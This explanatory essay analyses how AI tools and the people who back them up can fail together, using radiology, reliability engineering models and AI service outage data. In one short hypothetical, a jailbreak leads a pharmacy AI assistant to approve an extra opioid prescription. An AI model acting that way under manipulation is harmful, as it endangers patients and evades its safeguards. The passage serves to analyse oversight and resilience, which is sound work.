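# Linked failures of AI tools and their human backups

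## What a human backup for an AI tool is

Many organisations that give a task to an AI tool also name people to do it if the tool fails. These people are the tool's human backup. For example, radiologists back up software that reads scans, and call-centre staff back up chatbots. The arrangement is older than AI. Airline pilots have long backed up the autopilot, and much of the thinking about human backups comes from cockpits and factory control rooms. A backup's value depends on how well it performs on days when the tool has failed, and there are reasons to suspect that those days differ from others.

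A hospital's radiologists might work with an AI reader, software that marks likely injuries on a scan or drafts the report. Such tools are common, and Knowable Magazine reports that about three-quarters of some 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices were in radiology as of early 2026. If ransomware forces the hospital off its network one Saturday afternoon, the radiologists lose the AI reader too. If a coach crash then sends twenty injured people to the emergency department that night, the radiologists on duty have to read every scan unaided. One whole-body CT scan yields 2,000 to 5,000 images within three to five minutes, according to *Artificial intelligence in emergency trauma perioperative management*, and reading them is a bottleneck even in normal times, especially at night and on weekends, when fewer radiologists are at work.

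The coach crash is invented, but the rest has happened at real hospitals. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438* describes a ransomware attack in 2020 on a hospital in the Cleveland Clinic's network. Disconnecting the hospital protected the others. Its radiologists then viewed images on the scanner's own console, wrote their reports on paper and passed on results by phone and fax. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026) reports on a talk by Ellen Sun of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, who said, citing a 2015 study, that about 30% of unplanned radiology IT downtimes last 12 hours or more.

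### Backups, overseers and second machines

A human backup takes over the task from the AI, unlike an overseer, who checks the AI while it does the task. An organisation can also back up the AI with a second system, such as another supplier's model or an older program that follows fixed rules, so that no person has to take over.

Carmakers have had to draw these distinctions sharply. A chart from the engineering body SAE (2022) sorts driving automation by what the person in the driver's seat must do. With simpler features, that person must "constantly supervise", which makes them an overseer. With more advanced ones, the person must drive when the car requests it, which makes them a backup. The most advanced features never require anyone to take over. SAE's definition of the person who drives on request, which FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025) reproduces, requires them to be qualified,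 able to operate the vehicle, and receptive both to the car's requests and to "evident" failures. The definition therefore leaves out failures that give no sign, which nobody can stand ready for.

Elsewhere, organisations often count the same people as both the AI's checkers and its backup. In an informal poll by the radiologists' society RSNA, 68.4% of respondents agreed that AI was not good enough to read chest X-rays on its own, so a radiologist who checks the AI's draft in the morning may well be the person who has to manage without it at night. These are different jobs, because judging whether a marked shadow is a tumour is easier than finding the shadow.

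Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, makes the same complaint about banks and insurers, which routinely cite human oversight as their answer to AI failure. Shelby argues that oversight helps a service survive only if the firm staffs the manual route, keeps its people competent to work without the AI, and exercises the route often enough to keep it usable. Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" where a firm has let the manual process wither. The paper gives two stylised examples of how a firm can lose its backup. In one, a firm puts a chatbot in front of a staffed contact centre, which serves as a human backup until the firm gives in to the temptation to shrink it. In the other, a firm replaces a rules-based program for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model. The old program can serve as a machine backup if the firm keeps it running, but a firm that scraps it and has no manual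 route has no backup at all.

### Three ways for the AI to fail

In an outage, users such as the radiologists know at once that the tool is unavailable and that they must take over. This requires enough people, the skill to do the task without the tool, and some understanding of the current situation.

A silent failure is harder on the human backup than an outage, because the tool keeps answering and nothing signals that its answers are wrong. Shelby gives the example of a lender that starts lending to a new kind of customer. Its credit model still scores every application on time, and every availability monitor stays green, while the decisions get worse. Even skilled people can't help until somebody suspects a problem. From then on, they face much the same job as in an outage.

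The tool can also fail because someone manipulates it. A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Suppose a customer uses one to get a pharmacy's AI assistant to approve a second prescription for opioids. The assistant works normally for everybody else, so the usual accuracy checks may not detect the failure. Staff must recognise that someone is manipulating the tool and decide whether to switch it off for all users. Switching it off causes an outage, during which staff must do the tool's work themselves.

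People in the same backup role can differ in which of these demands they can meet. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) distinguishes an expert who has not been following the current situation, a reviewer who defers to the tool, and a reviewer whose competence has deteriorated. The first and third will struggle in an outage. The reviewer who defers may cope well in an outage but never step in during a silent failure.

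### Bainbridge's ironies

People worried about human backups long before today's AI. Bainbridge (1983) wrote in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, that designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, including taking over when conditions become abnormal.

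Automation also removes the practice that the operator needs for those tasks. A practised operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while one who is out of practice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Knowledge fades too, because people readily recall only what they use often. And someone who has not been running the plant doesn't know what state it is in. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time, even though the alarm means that something is probably wrong with the plant and that controlling it will take unusual actions. Bainbridge concluded that whoever takes over then should be more skilled than the average operator and have a lighter workload.

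Having a person watch the machine does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happened. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so that the operator does not see the trend until it is beyond control. She therefore held that "automatic systems should fail obviously", which was an early warning about silent failure.

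Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on operator training. *The Institutional Window* (2026) expresses this as a formula for the share of cases that people must work themselves to keep their skill steady: γ / (φπ + γ), where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the speed at which people learn and γ is the speed at which skill erodes. As π approaches zero, the share approaches one, because a reliable AI produces few failures to learn from. For radiology, the model gives a share of more than nine in ten. That figure comes from assumptions, not observations of radiologists, and depends heavily on the assumption that checking a correct AI answer teaches less than diagnosing a wrong one. If both taught equally well, the effect would disappear.

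Bainbridge reasoned from a handful of studies and did not estimate how often operators fail. Her proposed remedies included a short period of hands-on control in every shift, simulator practice, and automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. She is best read as describing a running cost of automation that an organisation can choose to pay.

### The argument and what would refute it

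Applied to AI tools, the worry gains a claim about timing. A crisis is a period when failure at the task does much more harm than usual, such as a blackout, epidemic, storm, war or market panic. The definition refers only to harm, so whether tools or people do any worse in a crisis remains a matter for evidence. The argument then runs:

1. AI tools fail more often in crises than at other times.
2. People are more likely to fail at the task when the AI has failed.
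3. Most of the harm from failure falls in crises.

A human backup is therefore less useful than the same people's performance on an ordinary day suggests, whether they are working alongside a functioning tool or doing a drill at a quiet time.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about people. If tools failed mainly in crises, and crises held most of the harm, but people coped as well as ever, a backup would be worth more than it seems in normal times, because it would be working when it was most needed.

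Incident records could refute the claim that a tool fails more often in crises by showing that its outages and wrong answers are just as frequent on other days. Many outages have ordinary causes. Sun mentioned malfunctions during planned maintenance and upgrades, which have no obvious connection with coach crashes. These malfunctions do tend to happen during the after-hours shift, when fewer radiologists are there to take over, so a tool and its backup can fail together without a crisis. Crises may also affect outages and wrong answers differently. A tool could stay online through a storm and still misread the unfamiliar cases that the storm brings in.

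The claim about people would be wrong if, on comparable cases, they succeeded as often after the AI had failed as at other times. There is some reason to doubt one part of the claim, that a crisis overwhelms the staff. On 22 July 2011 a terrorist set off a car bomb in Oslo and then shot dozens of people on the island of Utøya. *Radiology response in the emergency department during a mass casualty incident* (Young, Eggesbø and colleagues, 2016) reconstructs the next 15 hours at the regional trauma centre. Of the 24 patients in the study, 18 had a CT scan. Nineteen radiographers worked in addition to those on the rota. Ten of the 15 senior radiologists at work that day stayed on, and three more joined them. Staff numbers at least tripled, nobody turned down a request for imaging, and the department never ran out of scanning capacity.

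Some of that was luck. The attacks came during the Friday afternoon overlap between shifts, though also in July, when most Norwegians go on holiday, and other hospitals took the remaining emergency patients. More importantly, the department's computers were working and its radiologists had not spent years with an AI reader. Oslo is good evidence that a crisis need not overwhelm people, but it isn't evidence about people who have lost their tools or their practice. Gan and Gan say the worry about lost practice would be weakened if people's unaided ability stayed stable although they practised less, or if training maintained that ability at modest cost.

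Because crises are rare, a tool's ordinary failures can do more total harm than its failures in crises. If crises fill 1% of the time and a failure in one does ten times the usual harm, a tool that fails at a steady rate does only about 9% of its total harm in crises. If it also fails five times as often in crises, the share rises to about a third. For a screening programme that reads scans from healthy people all year round, ordinary misses may well matter more than any single crisis, while for a power grid, failures in crises probably matter more.

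### Hours and years

Some links between the AI's failure and the failure of its human backup act within a single event, over minutes or days. The ransomware that stops the AI reader also takes away the radiologists' usual screens, and the crash leaves them with many more patients. Reliance on the AI acts over years, as people who seldom do the task unaided get worse at it. Bainbridge made this distinction when she separated the operator's picture of the present moment from long-term knowledge and skill. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) make a similar distinction in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, between breakdowns while people are working with an AI and the loss of ability that follows long adoption.

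The gradual loss of human skill becomes apparent suddenly, when the AI tool fails. In a numerical model by Gan and Gan, an organisation with a fairly weak automated checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% at the moment it goes down. With a much better checker, the figures are 99.3% and 21.5%. The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and decide that routine practice is no longer worthwhile. They start to rebuild the skill once the checker is down, and after ten periods the gap between the two organisations has narrowed to six percentage points. Frimpong (2026) is more pessimistic about recovery, arguing in *AI Debris* that withdrawing an AI system does not bring back the ability it displaced. That paper is conceptual, however, and Frimpong concedes that no verified account shows how Amazon's recruiters were judging applicants after the company dropped its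 experimental hiring tool.

Effects on the two time scales can also conflict. An AI tool that often breaks down is a nuisance in the short term but keeps people in practice. In simulations for *The enrichment paradox* (2026), making a highly capable AI unavailable a quarter of the time raised the long-run level of human ability from 0.127 to 0.346. The size of the gain depends on how the model represents learning, but its direction fits Bainbridge's observation that frequent alarms give operators plenty of experience.

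They also need different tests. If a hospital switches off the AI reader on a quiet day, it will learn whether its radiologists can still read scans unaided, but not how many of them could get to work in a flood.

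## How linked failures reduce the value of a backup

Suppose an AI tool fails on 1 case in 100, and the people who back it up also fail on 1 case in 100. If the two fail independently, both fail on 1 case in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100). The people then correct 99% of the AI's failures, the same as their success rate on all cases. An organisation that assumes independence can measure the tool and the people separately, then multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both fail.

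Two failures are independent if knowing that one has happened does not change the chance of the other. If it raises that chance, the failures are positively dependent, and multiplying their separate probabilities makes the backup look better than it is. Dependence can also be negative. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, gives the example of two machines that shake or heat each other. When one is down for repair, the other works in better conditions and is less likely to fail.

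### The joint-failure formula

An organisation can do without the assumption of independence by sorting cases according to the conditions in which they arise, such as ordinary days and crises. It works out the chance of a joint failure in each condition and adds the results:

P(both fail) = Σ P(c) × P(AI fails | c) × P(human fails | AI fails, c)

The sum runs over every condition c, and the vertical bar means "given".

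P(c) is the share of cases that arise in condition c, which can differ from the share of time spent in that condition. A crisis that lasts 1% of the year may bring far more than 1% of the year's cases. P(AI fails | c) is the tool's failure rate in condition c, counting outages, silent failures and jailbreaks.

P(human fails | AI fails, c) is the easiest factor to get wrong. It can't be estimated from people's error rate on ordinary work, and even their general error rate in a crisis may mislead, because the AI's failure can change their job. Outages and silent failures make different demands on people, so an organisation may need a separate figure for each.

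Dividing the sum by the AI's overall failure rate gives the conditional failure probability, which is the chance that the human backup fails when the AI has failed. Coverage is one minus this probability.

The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it always holds, but its usefulness depends on the choice of conditions. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, use a very similar sum for people who read X-rays with the help of software. They advise grouping cases so that, within each group, the person's chance of failing is practically the same for every case, and so is the machine's. Broader groups can hide a link between the failures, and very narrow groups contain too few cases to estimate these chances.

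### A worked example

Suppose a hospital's AI reader handles a million scans, 99% in ordinary conditions and 1% in crises. The AI fails on 0.1% of the ordinary scans and 20% of the crisis scans. Radiologists working unaided fail on 2% of the ordinary scans and 40% of the crisis scans. Within each condition, the radiologists are equally likely to fail whether or not the AI does. These figures are invented.

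| | Ordinary | Crisis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 990,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| AI fails | 990 | 2,000 | 2,990 |
| Radiologists fail too | 20 | 800 | 820 |
| Coverage | 98% | 60% | 72.6% |

Averaged over all one million scans, the radiologists would fail on 2.38%. Someone who assumed that their failures were independent of the AI tool's would therefore estimate coverage at 97.6% and expect about 71 joint failures. The actual coverage is 72.6%, with 820 joint failures.

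The gap appears even though the AI and the radiologists fail independently within each condition, because when the AI fails, a crisis is probably under way. Crises account for only 1% of the scans but 67% of the AI's failures, so the radiologists do most of their backup work during crises, when they perform worst.

Coverage drops in this way only if both the AI and the radiologists fail more often in crises. If the AI had the same overall failure rate but spread its failures evenly, coverage would return to 97.6%, even though the radiologists would still fail on 40% of crisis scans. If the radiologists failed on 2% of scans both in and out of crises, coverage would be 98%, however often the AI failed in crises.

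In this example, halving the radiologists' failure rate in crises would raise coverage to 86.0%, while eliminating all of their errors on ordinary scans would raise it only to 73.2%.

Improving the AI can lower coverage. If the supplier cut the AI's ordinary failures by a factor of ten, joint failures would fall slightly, from 820 to 802, but coverage would drop to 61.8% because nearly all the remaining failures would occur in crises. Patients would be slightly better off, so low coverage alone isn't a reason to prefer the older tool. These calculations give all failures equal weight, although failures in crises may do more harm. They also hold the radiologists' skill constant, although it may fade.

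### Shared causes and the beta factor

Engineers who build safety systems have long had the same problem with duplicate equipment. A plant may have two pressure sensors so that one can cover for the other, but both will miss a dangerous rise in pressure if solids plug the pipe connection they share or a technician miscalibrates both. These are common-cause failures, in which one cause makes supposedly separate parts fail.

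The beta-factor model is the usual way to allow for linked failures. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2023) traces it to the nuclear industry in 1974 and identifies 20 versions. The model became the de facto standard because IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic control and protection systems, recommends it.

Beta, or β, is the share of a unit's failures that come from a cause that also disables its twin. If each of two units fails with probability Q, the chance that both fail is roughly:

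βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The term βQ covers shared causes, and the squared term covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If Q is 1% and β is 10%, the units fail together about 11 times in 10,000, compared with once if their failures were independent. Even a β of 1% nearly doubles the rate of joint failure.

Adding a third or fourth unit makes it less likely that all the units will fail at once by coincidence, but it does not remove the causes of failure they share. In the NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) concludes that redundancy cannot reduce the probability of failure below that of the common causes. Jones estimates that these causes typically account for a tenth of all failures.

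Engineers often estimate β with a checklist because common-cause failures are so rare that few plants have enough of them to estimate it directly. Rausand describes the checklist in IEC 61508 as having about 40 yes-or-no questions on topics such as physical separation, diversity of design and staff training. It gives a β of 0.5% to 5% for the logic units that process signals, and 1% to 10% for sensors and the devices that carry out the safety action.

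Other checklists allow higher values. The one used in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) reaches 30% for hardware with poor defences. Its designer chose the limits to match values in the published literature, and reliability engineers judged how much weight to give each defence. For software, Shorthill and colleagues widened the range to 0.1% to 99.9%, because identical copies of a program contain identical defects.

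None of these figures describes a person paired with a machine. Shorthill and colleagues use a version of the model that applies only to identical components with identical failure probabilities. In the hospital example, the joint failures make up 27% of the AI's failures but only 3.4% of the failures the radiologists would have if they read every scan unaided, so no single β fits both.

The model also treats a shared cause as disabling both units outright, whereas a crisis in the example only makes each more likely to fail. Since β can't be negative, the model can't represent people who do better when the machine is down.

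It also doesn't deal with failures that spread from the machine to the people. When a chatbot goes down and its users overwhelm the call-centre staff, the chatbot's failure causes the staff's failure. Rausand cites a 1980 definition by Smith and Watson that excludes such cascades from common-cause failures. The distinction matters little to someone who relies on the backup, and the last factor of the joint-failure formula covers both kinds of failure.

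The engineers' habit of searching for shared causes applies to AI tools and their human backups better than their numbers do. Rausand separates the root cause, which explains why one part failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several parts were vulnerable to the same cause. Typical coupling factors include shared software, location, procedures and maintenance staff. A radiologist and an AI reader may well depend on the same network, images and building, even though they work in largely different ways.

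If analysts can identify a shared cause, they can include it separately in the calculation. Suppose that ransomware accounts for a tenth of the AI's failures in crises and also stops the radiologists from seeing any images. The radiologists then fail in all of the ransomware cases and in 40% of the AI's other failures, or 46% of its failures overall. Coverage drops from 72.6% to 68.6%. Calling in more radiologists would not recover the scans affected by ransomware, because they could not open them either.

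### Cases that are hard for everyone

Two layers can also fail together without any event that affects both, because some cases are harder than others. The mathematics comes from research on software. In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical programs safer by having several teams write separate versions, expecting the teams to make unrelated mistakes. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that this expectation fails even if the teams never communicate.

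The argument starts from the difficulty of a case x, written θ(x), which is the proportion of all the programs teams might write that would fail on x. Two of those programs chosen at random each fail on x with probability θ(x), and neither affects the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². The overall chance that both fail is the average of θ(x)² across all cases, weighted by how often each case comes up.

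The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between cases, is by definition the average of θ² minus the square of the average of θ. Rearranging gives:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared mean is the chance that two programs would both fail if their failures were independent. Unless every case is equally hard, the variance is positive, so even programs that teams write in complete isolation will fail together more often than that.

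The effect can be large. Suppose that no program fails on 90% of cases, and that each program has a 10% chance of failing on each of the rest, which are hard. Each program then fails on 1 case in 100 overall, as in the calculation that opened this section. But adding the squared mean (0.0001) to the variance (0.0009) shows that two programs fail together on 1 case in 1,000, ten times as often as independence implies. This is because one program's failure means the case is hard, so the other program's chance of failing on it is 10% rather than 1%.

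*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a more extreme example, with five kinds of case that range from trivial to very hard. A single program fails on 58 cases in 10,000. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on about one case in 30,000, but in this example both fail on about one in 270.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared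 the results with those of a reference program.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. Yet 1,255 tests caused more than one program to fail, and two of those caused eight to fail. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, only about 126 tests would have caused more than one to fail.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs, but similar mistakes did not always produce joint failures. Comparing the mistakes alone would therefore not show how often programs failed together. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer after rounding. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times. Other programmers forgot that three points also lie on a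 straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. This caused failures on 231 tests in one program and 37 in another, and all 37 were among the 231.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from a single application and might not extend to others. The result also doesn't rule out that duplication is worthwhile. Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three of these programs, deciding by majority vote, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups did worse than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular group will perform.

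### When people and machines find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee's result suits layers of the same kind, such as two radiologists with similar training. A radiologist and an AI reader may struggle with different scans. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the result to layers that people develop by different methods. Each kind of layer, A or B, then has its own difficulty function, and:

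P(both fail) = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for one layer also tend to be hard for the other. If they tend to be easier for the other, the covariance is negative, and the backup is worth more than it would be if the two layers failed independently.

If two layers each fail one time in ten on their hardest tenth of cases and never otherwise, each fails on 1 case in 100 overall. If the same tenth is hard for both, they fail together on 1 case in 1,000. If the hard cases overlap only by chance, 1% of cases are hard for both, and the layers fail together on 1 case in 10,000, as independence predicts. If the hard cases don't overlap, the layers never fail together. Testing each layer separately could not distinguish these situations, because each layer's own failure rate is the same in all three.

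In the hospital example, the covariance is about 0.00075, while the product of the two average failure rates is 0.00007. More than nine-tenths of the joint failures occur because crises are hard for both the AI tool and its human backup.

There is little evidence that covariance is negative in practice. Littlewood and colleagues mention a positive value in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but they call that experiment rather contrived. They see no way to justify assuming a negative value for a real system. Using different methods still helps when the covariance is positive, as long as the hard cases overlap less than they would for two layers of the same kind. Whether different cases would be hard for a second AI model also needs to be measured.

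The value of a backup also depends on how reliable it is. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a very different second layer can be so unreliable that another layer of the original kind would have been better. A person who makes quite different mistakes from the AI, but makes them very often, may be a worse backup than another AI model.

Strigini and colleagues applied this reasoning to breast screening, in which software marks suspicious features on an X-ray and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. The reader is more an overseer than a backup, but the same arithmetic applies. If the reader and the software searched separately, the chance that both missed a cancer would be the product of their miss rates plus the covariance. Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers search separately once they have the software's marks, so they gave the reader one miss rate for cancers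 the software marks and another for cancers it misses.

Their numerical illustration does not describe any actual product, though they consider the sizes of the figures realistic:

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in routine screening | 90% | 10% |
| Software misses | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses, after the software succeeds | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses, after the software fails | 18% | 90% |

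Readers in this illustration catch only 54% of the cancers that the software misses, based on the figures in the table. They miss 18.9% of all cancers, so they would catch about 81% of the software's misses if their own misses were unrelated to the software's. Part of the gap exists because difficult cancers are hard for both. If readers missed 14% of easy cancers and 40% of difficult ones, whether or not the software caught them, they would still catch only 76% of the cancers that the software misses.

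The rest comes from the readers' higher miss rates after the software has failed. The missing marks may mislead readers, but Strigini and colleagues warn that the same pattern can arise if each class still contains both easier and harder cancers. The software and the reader would then both tend to miss the harder ones, even if readers ignored the marks.

Coverage also depends on the mix of cases. Trial organisers often include an unusually high share of cancers to shorten the trial, and the mix of easy and difficult cancers may also differ from routine screening. In the illustration, 20% of the cancers in the trial are difficult, compared with 10% in routine screening, so coverage in the trial is 39% even though the readers and software are the same. A hospital that wants to use trial results has to reweight them for its own patients.

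Strigini and colleagues also asked where a developer should improve the software. Cutting its misses on easy cancers by a factor of ten lowers the share of all cancers that readers miss from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. The effect is larger, even though difficult cancers are much rarer, because readers depend far more on the software for them.

Such forecasts assume that readers' behaviour stays the same, but readers might pay less attention as the software gets better. Cancers are so rare in screening, though, that readers might not notice the improvement. The figures also don't show how readers would cope in an outage, since a person given wrong advice may do better or worse than one given no advice. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed data on 50 professionals who read 180 mammograms with and without computer support. In *How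 to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, they warn that computer aids can make decisions worse and that common methods of assessment may miss this.

### The THERP formulas for linked human errors

Nuclear safety analysts often have to judge how likely a person is to fail at a task after a failure at an earlier one, without enough data to estimate a covariance. Many use the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. The analyst considers how closely the two tasks are related in function, place and time, then picks one of five levels of dependence. Each level has a formula that takes the chance of failing at the later task if the tasks were independent and gives the chance of failing at it after the earlier failure.

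The table works the formulas for p = 0.01. The last column assumes that the earlier task also fails 1 time in 100.

| Dependence | Formula | Chance of failure after the earlier failure | Joint failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 1% | 100 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 5.95% | 595 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 15.1% | 1,514 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 50.5% | 5,050 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10,000 |

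All five follow one formula, a + (1 − a)p, where a is the weight on certain failure. The weight is 5% for low dependence, 14.3% for moderate and 50% for high. The result can't fall below a, however small p is. At low dependence, a person who is ten times as reliable, with p = 0.001, still fails about 5.1% of the time after an earlier failure. Coverage rises only from 94.1% to 94.9%, so weakening the link would raise it much more than making the person more reliable.

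To use THERP for a human backup, an analyst would treat the AI's failure as the earlier task. This stretches the method, which was designed for successive human actions. The hospital example corresponds to a weight of about 26%, between THERP's moderate and high levels, but THERP would not help the hospital discover that crises were responsible.

The THERP handbook gave no documented basis for the weights and recommended revising them once data became available, according to *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026). Analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

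Yang and Park began to replace THERP's dependence weights with estimates based on data from student operators starting up a simulated nuclear plant. They measured how often operators who failed at one action also failed at a later one, and compared that rate with an assumed basic error rate of 0.1%. For eight pairs of actions, the weights ranged from about 20% to 100%, well above THERP's value for low dependence. However, each estimate came from only 12 to 16 trials and one or two joint failures. Every pair they list had at least one joint failure, so pairs with little or no dependence may be missing.

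The preliminary analysis also suggests that separation helps. Other things being equal, the estimated weight was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions involved different areas of the control display. If larger studies confirm this, it would be a reason to give backup staff their own screens and data, rather than have them work from the display on which the AI went wrong.

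## How often AI services go down, and whether they go down together

Many AI tools run on models hosted by OpenAI, Anthropic or another large provider. When the provider goes down, so does the tool, and its users have to wait, switch to another provider or do the work themselves. How often this happens is one part of the AI's failure rate in the joint-failure formula. The more often providers go down at the same time, the less work a second provider can spare the human backup.

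### What the providers report

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the availability of their services over the previous 90 days. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives the figures as of 4 September 2026, which work out as follows:

| Service | Availability | Downtime in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.64% | 7.8 hours |
| OpenAI's APIs | 99.94% | 1.3 hours |
| claude.ai | 99.4% | 13.0 hours |
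| Claude API | 99.5% | 10.8 hours |

Other companies' software connects to a model through an API, so the API figures matter most for services such as a bank's chatbot.

Claude was less reliable earlier in the year. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) puts the Claude API at about 99.05% over the 90 days to late April, or roughly 20 hours of disruption, and calls this substandard for enterprise software. On 10 June, Anthropic (2026) reported 98.82% for claude.ai, which is more than 25 hours. By 26 August, Anthropic's (2026) figure had risen to 99.36%, or about 14 hours. An organisation that relies on the previous quarter's figure could therefore misjudge downtime by a factor of nearly two.

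The percentages also hide some of the problems users experience. OpenAI warns that its figures are averages across all subscription tiers, models and error types, so a particular customer's availability may be higher or lower. Providers also give less weight to partial outages, which affect a relatively small share of users. OpenAI counted a minute of partial outage as only 0.3 minutes, according to *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025). On 4 September, OpenAI's page showed 100% availability for its coding tool, Codex, although the company had reported errors in four Codex components the day before.

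### Why complaints are not downtime

The company Ookla measures disruption through its website Downdetector, where people report problems with online services. It defines a high-disruption day as one on which a service draws more than ten times its median number of daily reports. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* lists a total of six such days for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot in the first quarter of 2025, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

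Taken at face value, this means Claude was seriously disrupted on more than 40% of days. Yet Anthropic reported less than 1% downtime for its API over a 90-day period that mostly overlaps that quarter.

Much of the difference comes from Ookla counting complaints, which depend on how many people use a service as well as on how badly it fails. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* notes that Claude drew almost no complaints in early 2025 but averaged 2,830 a day by March 2026, three times as many as in February. If Ookla took the median over all 16 months of its data, growth alone would push many of Claude's later days over the threshold. ChatGPT, which already had many users, would rarely cross it.

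The number of complaints is also a poor measure of how long an outage lasts. On 3 September 2026, reports of problems peaked at more than 35,000 for ChatGPT and about 1,400 for Claude, even though Claude's problems lasted longer. Google's Gemini drew around 500 reports that day without any official outage. Ookla's count is good evidence that more people now notice when AI services fail, but it can't be used as the failure rate in the joint-failure formula.

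### The first systematic study

Chu and colleagues collected every outage and incident that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had published on their status pages up to 31 August 2024. The data cover eight services and 542 incident reports.

The median incident took around an hour to resolve, and more than 90% ended within ten hours, though 6% to 8% lasted over a day. The unplanned radiology downtimes that Sun described tend to last longer. Many tasks can wait an hour, so a short outage may not require a human backup unless the task is urgent, such as a scan of a suspected stroke.

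Nobody knows at the start of an outage how long it will last. When ChatGPT went down on 10 April 2024, OpenAI's engineers took 2.7 hours to find the fault and ten minutes to repair it. A manager deciding whether to call in extra staff would have had little information for most of that time.

Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were more common on weekdays, and those at all three companies peaked between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. Pacific time. Staff in American offices are at work during those hours, but for a hospital in London they run from 4 p.m. to midnight.

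Chu and colleagues also checked which services failed together. About 72% of Anthropic's incidents hit all three of its services, so a customer who lost the Claude app could rarely switch to the API. OpenAI kept its services better separated, and only 8% of its incidents hit all four.

They saw no correlation between outages at different providers and suggested that customers could use one provider as a backup for another, but their data are less clear. Claude had outages on 29 days, and ChatGPT also had outages on seven of those days, or 24%. ChatGPT had outages on 11% of all days. If the two services' outages were unrelated, about three shared days would be expected, and seven or more would occur about one time in 25.

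That is weak evidence of a link, because the study compared 19 pairs of services from different providers, and one pair could easily look unusual by chance. Both services also failed more on weekdays. If all their outages had fallen on weekdays, they would be expected to share between four and five outage days by chance. By contrast, Character.AI shared one outage day with ChatGPT and none with Claude, fewer than chance would predict, although both Character.AI and Anthropic used Google's cloud. Two services that fail on the same day may also fail hours apart, in which case each could still have covered for the other.

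These data are now more than two years old. *FAILS* (Battaglini-Fischer, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) extended the collection to January 2025 and added a fourth provider, but reported joint failures only within each company. By then, Anthropic's total had risen from 141 incident reports to 225, so it was publishing them more than twice as fast as before. AI companies have since started to rent computing capacity from their rivals, which gives their services a new way to fail together.

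### The outages of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down on the morning of 3 September 2026. Walker (2026) observed in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common, but that it is unusual for all three services to fail at once.

The times below are Pacific and come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

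| Service | Start | End | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | About 6:30 a.m. | About 10:05 a.m. | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT | About 7:43 a.m. | Fix at about 8:17 a.m. | A routing error |

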